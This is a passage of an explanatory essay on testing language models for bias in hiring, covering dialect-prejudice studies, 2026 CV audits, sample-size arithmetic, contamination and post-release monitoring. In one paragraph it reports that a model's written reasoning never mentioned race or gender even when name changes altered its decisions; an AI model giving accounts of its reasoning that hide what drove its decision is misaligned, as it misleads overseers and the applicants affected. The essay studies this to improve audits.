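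The benchmark-style tests used short fragments. In one, a model read that a physician hired a secretary because "he" was overwhelmed with clients, and had to say who "he" was. In another, it continued a phrase such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. For the realistic tests, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, short profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for learners of English. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 occupations and counted the pronouns.

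They used three measures of bias. Skew is the average of the male share minus the female share across occupations. Neutrality is the average size of that difference, ignoring its direction. Stereotype is how much more often the results follow the usual pattern than reverse it. A model that always followed the usual pattern, making every physician a man and every secretary a woman, would have a skew of 0, because the list has 20 mostly male and 20 mostly female occupations. It would score 1, the worst possible, on the other two measures.

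The seven models included three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased on all three benchmark-style measures. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased on two of nine measures (three for each of three tasks), while picking a size at random would be right on three of the nine on average. The results for Google's Flan-PaLM models were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a firm that tested its model on bedtime stories would learn little about bias in its English exercises.

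The study covers one kind of bias in models that are now old, and Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users. But hiring tests have the same weakness. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed bias in such tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic took real CVs from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whom to interview, with an instruction against bias in every prompt.

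Four open models showed gaps of about 2 points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Those gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also limited interviews to the top 10 per cent of candidates.

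Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but the gaps persisted after they removed it. They left out the detailed job descriptions that any real employer would have, so the gaps in a working system could be larger or smaller. The retailer has to test with its own job advertisements and the exact prompt it intends to use, and test again if it rewrites the prompt.

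### Dialect prejudice that direct questions miss

Tests that change a name or mention a group directly can also miss a bias that depends on how people write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a technique in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, and a second set in which the tweets in the two dialects had different meanings. For each text, they measured how likely a model was to describe the writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". Race was never mentioned, so in the matched pairs only the dialect could explain a difference.

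The researchers tested twelve versions of five language models, including GPT-4. The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. When asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more positive answers. Training on human preferences widened this difference. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives given in answer to direct questions improved from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had received such training, while those linked to the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models were better at processing the dialect but more prejudiced against it, so a test of comprehension alone would have missed the prejudice.

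Hofmann and colleagues also had models decide imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second. No court decides cases this way, so Lum and colleagues' objection to contrived tests applies here too. The results show that dialect can change a model's decision, but they are poor estimates of how much it would do so in practice.

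Later tests found the same prejudice in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the same 2,019 pairs for twelve traits, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between dialects was larger when the models saw both versions together than when they rated each alone, which matters for any system that ranks people by comparing them in pairs. Labelling the dialects made the gap larger still. Hofmann and colleagues had received kinder answers to direct questions, but those questions were about African Americans as a group.

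Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added two Nigerian varieties of English and asked about tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten open models they tested linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to worse adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard for tenants and worse as the relationship became closer. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so they may differ from what Nigerians write. Still, testing African American English as the only dialect would have missed the variety the models treated worst.

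### Hiring audits from 2026

The direction of bias has also changed over time. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one to favour White names. Later models, released up to April 2026, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, and the largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

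In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and found little or no bias linked to names that suggested race, ethnicity or Indian caste. They also had the models judge applicants in six ways, including pass or fail, a score and a comparison of two applicants. Scores generally distinguished better-qualified applicants more reliably than pass or fail did, and in comparisons the order of the two CVs significantly affected which applicant won. They conclude that an organisation has to test the whole configured system, including its rules and prompts, because results for the model alone do not apply to that system.

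Both audits changed only names, so their findings don't show that the problem is nearly solved. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested CVs without names. They wrote one CV for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each CV, which differed only in languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. A version might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, or Mandarin and a robotics club. The versions represented men and women from four ethnic groups, and the jobs required none of the added details.

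Across 18 models, CVs altered to suggest Chinese and Caucasian men tended to rank highest, and those altered to suggest Malay and Indian women tended to rank lowest. Indian applicants did worst when a model chose between an altered CV and the original, and Malay women did worst when it scored each CV. Asking the model to explain its choice slightly increased the average gap. Tan and colleagues used deliberately stereotyped details, so the gaps show what can influence a model but do not measure discrimination in real hiring.

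Languages were the main clue to ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the added details, but hardly at all once the languages were removed. The retailer cannot remove them, because shop assistants' languages are relevant to their work.

### How many test cases each group needs

Suppose a system makes mistakes on 10 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of another. A tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of announcing one where none exists. The number of test cases needed in each group is about

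*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. The bracket is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, which divided by 0.02² gives 489. Multiplying by 7.84 gives about 3,800 test cases per group.

The retailer receives about 200 applications a year from people over 55, who are 2 per cent of its applicants. The table shows what this means for gaps of different sizes.

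| Error rates | Test cases per group | Total applications, if the test set is proportional | Years to collect enough from over-55s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 740,000 | 74 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 190,000 | 19 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 34,000 | 3.4 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 10,000 | 1 |

If the retailer counts errors only among suitable applicants, who are a quarter of all applicants, every waiting time becomes four times as long. Using every younger applicant it has would help a little. Even with an unlimited number of them, distinguishing a 10 per cent error rate from a 12 per cent one would need about 2,100 older applicants.

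Combined groups take even longer to test. If one in twenty applicants over 55 has a foreign diploma, the retailer sees ten such people a year and would need 380 years to collect 3,800. Tan and colleagues found that ethnicity and gender together produced patterns that neither would reveal alone, so testers cannot ignore combinations. Their eight groups form 28 pairs, and if a tester checks all 28 at the 5 per cent level, one or two will look significant on average even if the system has no real gaps. Dividing the 5 per cent among the 28 comparisons, a standard correction, raises the requirement from 3,800 to about 7,700 cases per group.

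A small test is likely to miss a real gap between groups. With 400 cases in each group, the chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10 and 12 per cent is about 15 per cent. If the law treats a system as fair until a test proves a gap, providers have an incentive to test few people. A regulator could instead make the provider show that the gap is below a stated limit. But if the limit were 2 points, a provider whose system had an error rate of exactly 10 per cent in both groups would need about 3,900 cases per group for an 80 per cent chance of passing, and many honest small providers would fail for lack of data.

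Paired tests need fewer cases. If the model's answers to the two versions differ in 5.8 per cent of pairs, as they did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 1,100 pairs are enough to detect a 2-point gap, and testers can create as many pairs as they need. The method works for names but poorly for age, because changing only the date of birth produces a 58-year-old with the career of a 24-year-old, while a realistic older applicant differs in dozens of other ways.

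### What a good test result leaves open

Even a large test on the right people provides little evidence about uses it didn't cover, as the general safety tests in Bakman and colleagues' experiment showed. A general assistant will always have more untested uses than tested ones.

A test can show which part of an input affects the result, as Tan and colleagues did with languages, but not where the model learned to react to it. If older applicants score badly, the cause could be a shortage of text by older people, hostile text about them, later training or the retailer's own prompt. Asking the model to explain its decision does not help. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

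A firm can sometimes repair a bias without knowing its cause. Karvonen and Marks found the internal signals for race and gender in four open models and neutralised them, which kept the gaps between groups below 2.5 points in every setting they tried. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so customers of a closed model cannot use it, and someone must know which bias to look for.

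The retailer's test results can also go out of date, because a supplier may change the model behind a remote service without telling customers. Gao and colleagues compared named releases, not silent updates, but their figures show how much results can change. The gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o mini, about fourteen months later.

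Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can also distort a comparison between groups. Elazar and colleagues found it in open corpora. Suppose a model's true error rate is 12 per cent for each of two groups, but its training data contained a fifth of one group's test questions, which it now always answers correctly. The measured error for that group is 0.8 × 12, or 9.6 per cent, so the test shows a gap that does not exist. If the leaked questions belong to the group that the model serves worse, they can hide a real gap. Outsiders cannot check a closed corpus for leaks, so disclosing training data would also make tests more trustworthy.

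Hiring audits may have a subtler version of this problem. Gao and colleagues took their names from lists in well-known studies of employer discrimination, and web corpora probably contain those studies. The audit cannot show whether models treat equally distinctive names outside the lists the same way. The retailer's own past applications are safer test material because they were never on the web.

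### Monitoring after release

Defenders of testing can reply that it need not stop when the product goes on sale. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires assessment before release and monitoring afterward, and their list of tests includes checks for drift, or changes in the data a system receives. Tan and colleagues likewise want employers to keep watching for changes in bias.

Monitoring is a good way to detect model updates that the supplier hasn't announced. The retailer could keep a fixed set of 1,100 paired CVs, run them through the system every month with the prompt it actually uses, and compare the answers with last month's. A sudden change in the answers would show that something had happened to the model. The comparison would also catch the effects of the retailer's own edits to the prompt.

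Testing works less well on real applicants. The retailer learns how suitable someone was only if a recruiter looks closely at the application, and recruiters look least closely at people the system ranks low. To find wrongly rejected applicants, it would need recruiters to assess a random sample of the low-ranked ones without seeing their scores. It would also have only about 17 applicants over 55 a month.

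A company that sells one hiring system to many employers could pool their results. With 100 customers of the retailer's size, it would see about 20,000 older applicants a year. If all the customers also sent recruiters' judgements, it would take ten weeks to collect the 3,800 cases needed to detect the gap, but the system would already have ranked those people. The pooled figure would describe the average customer, so the figure for a shop chain in Portugal could still differ. Pooling is harder for ethnic origin than for age, because Article 4a bars other parties from receiving sensitive data collected to detect bias. Each employer would have to calculate its own figures and send only totals.
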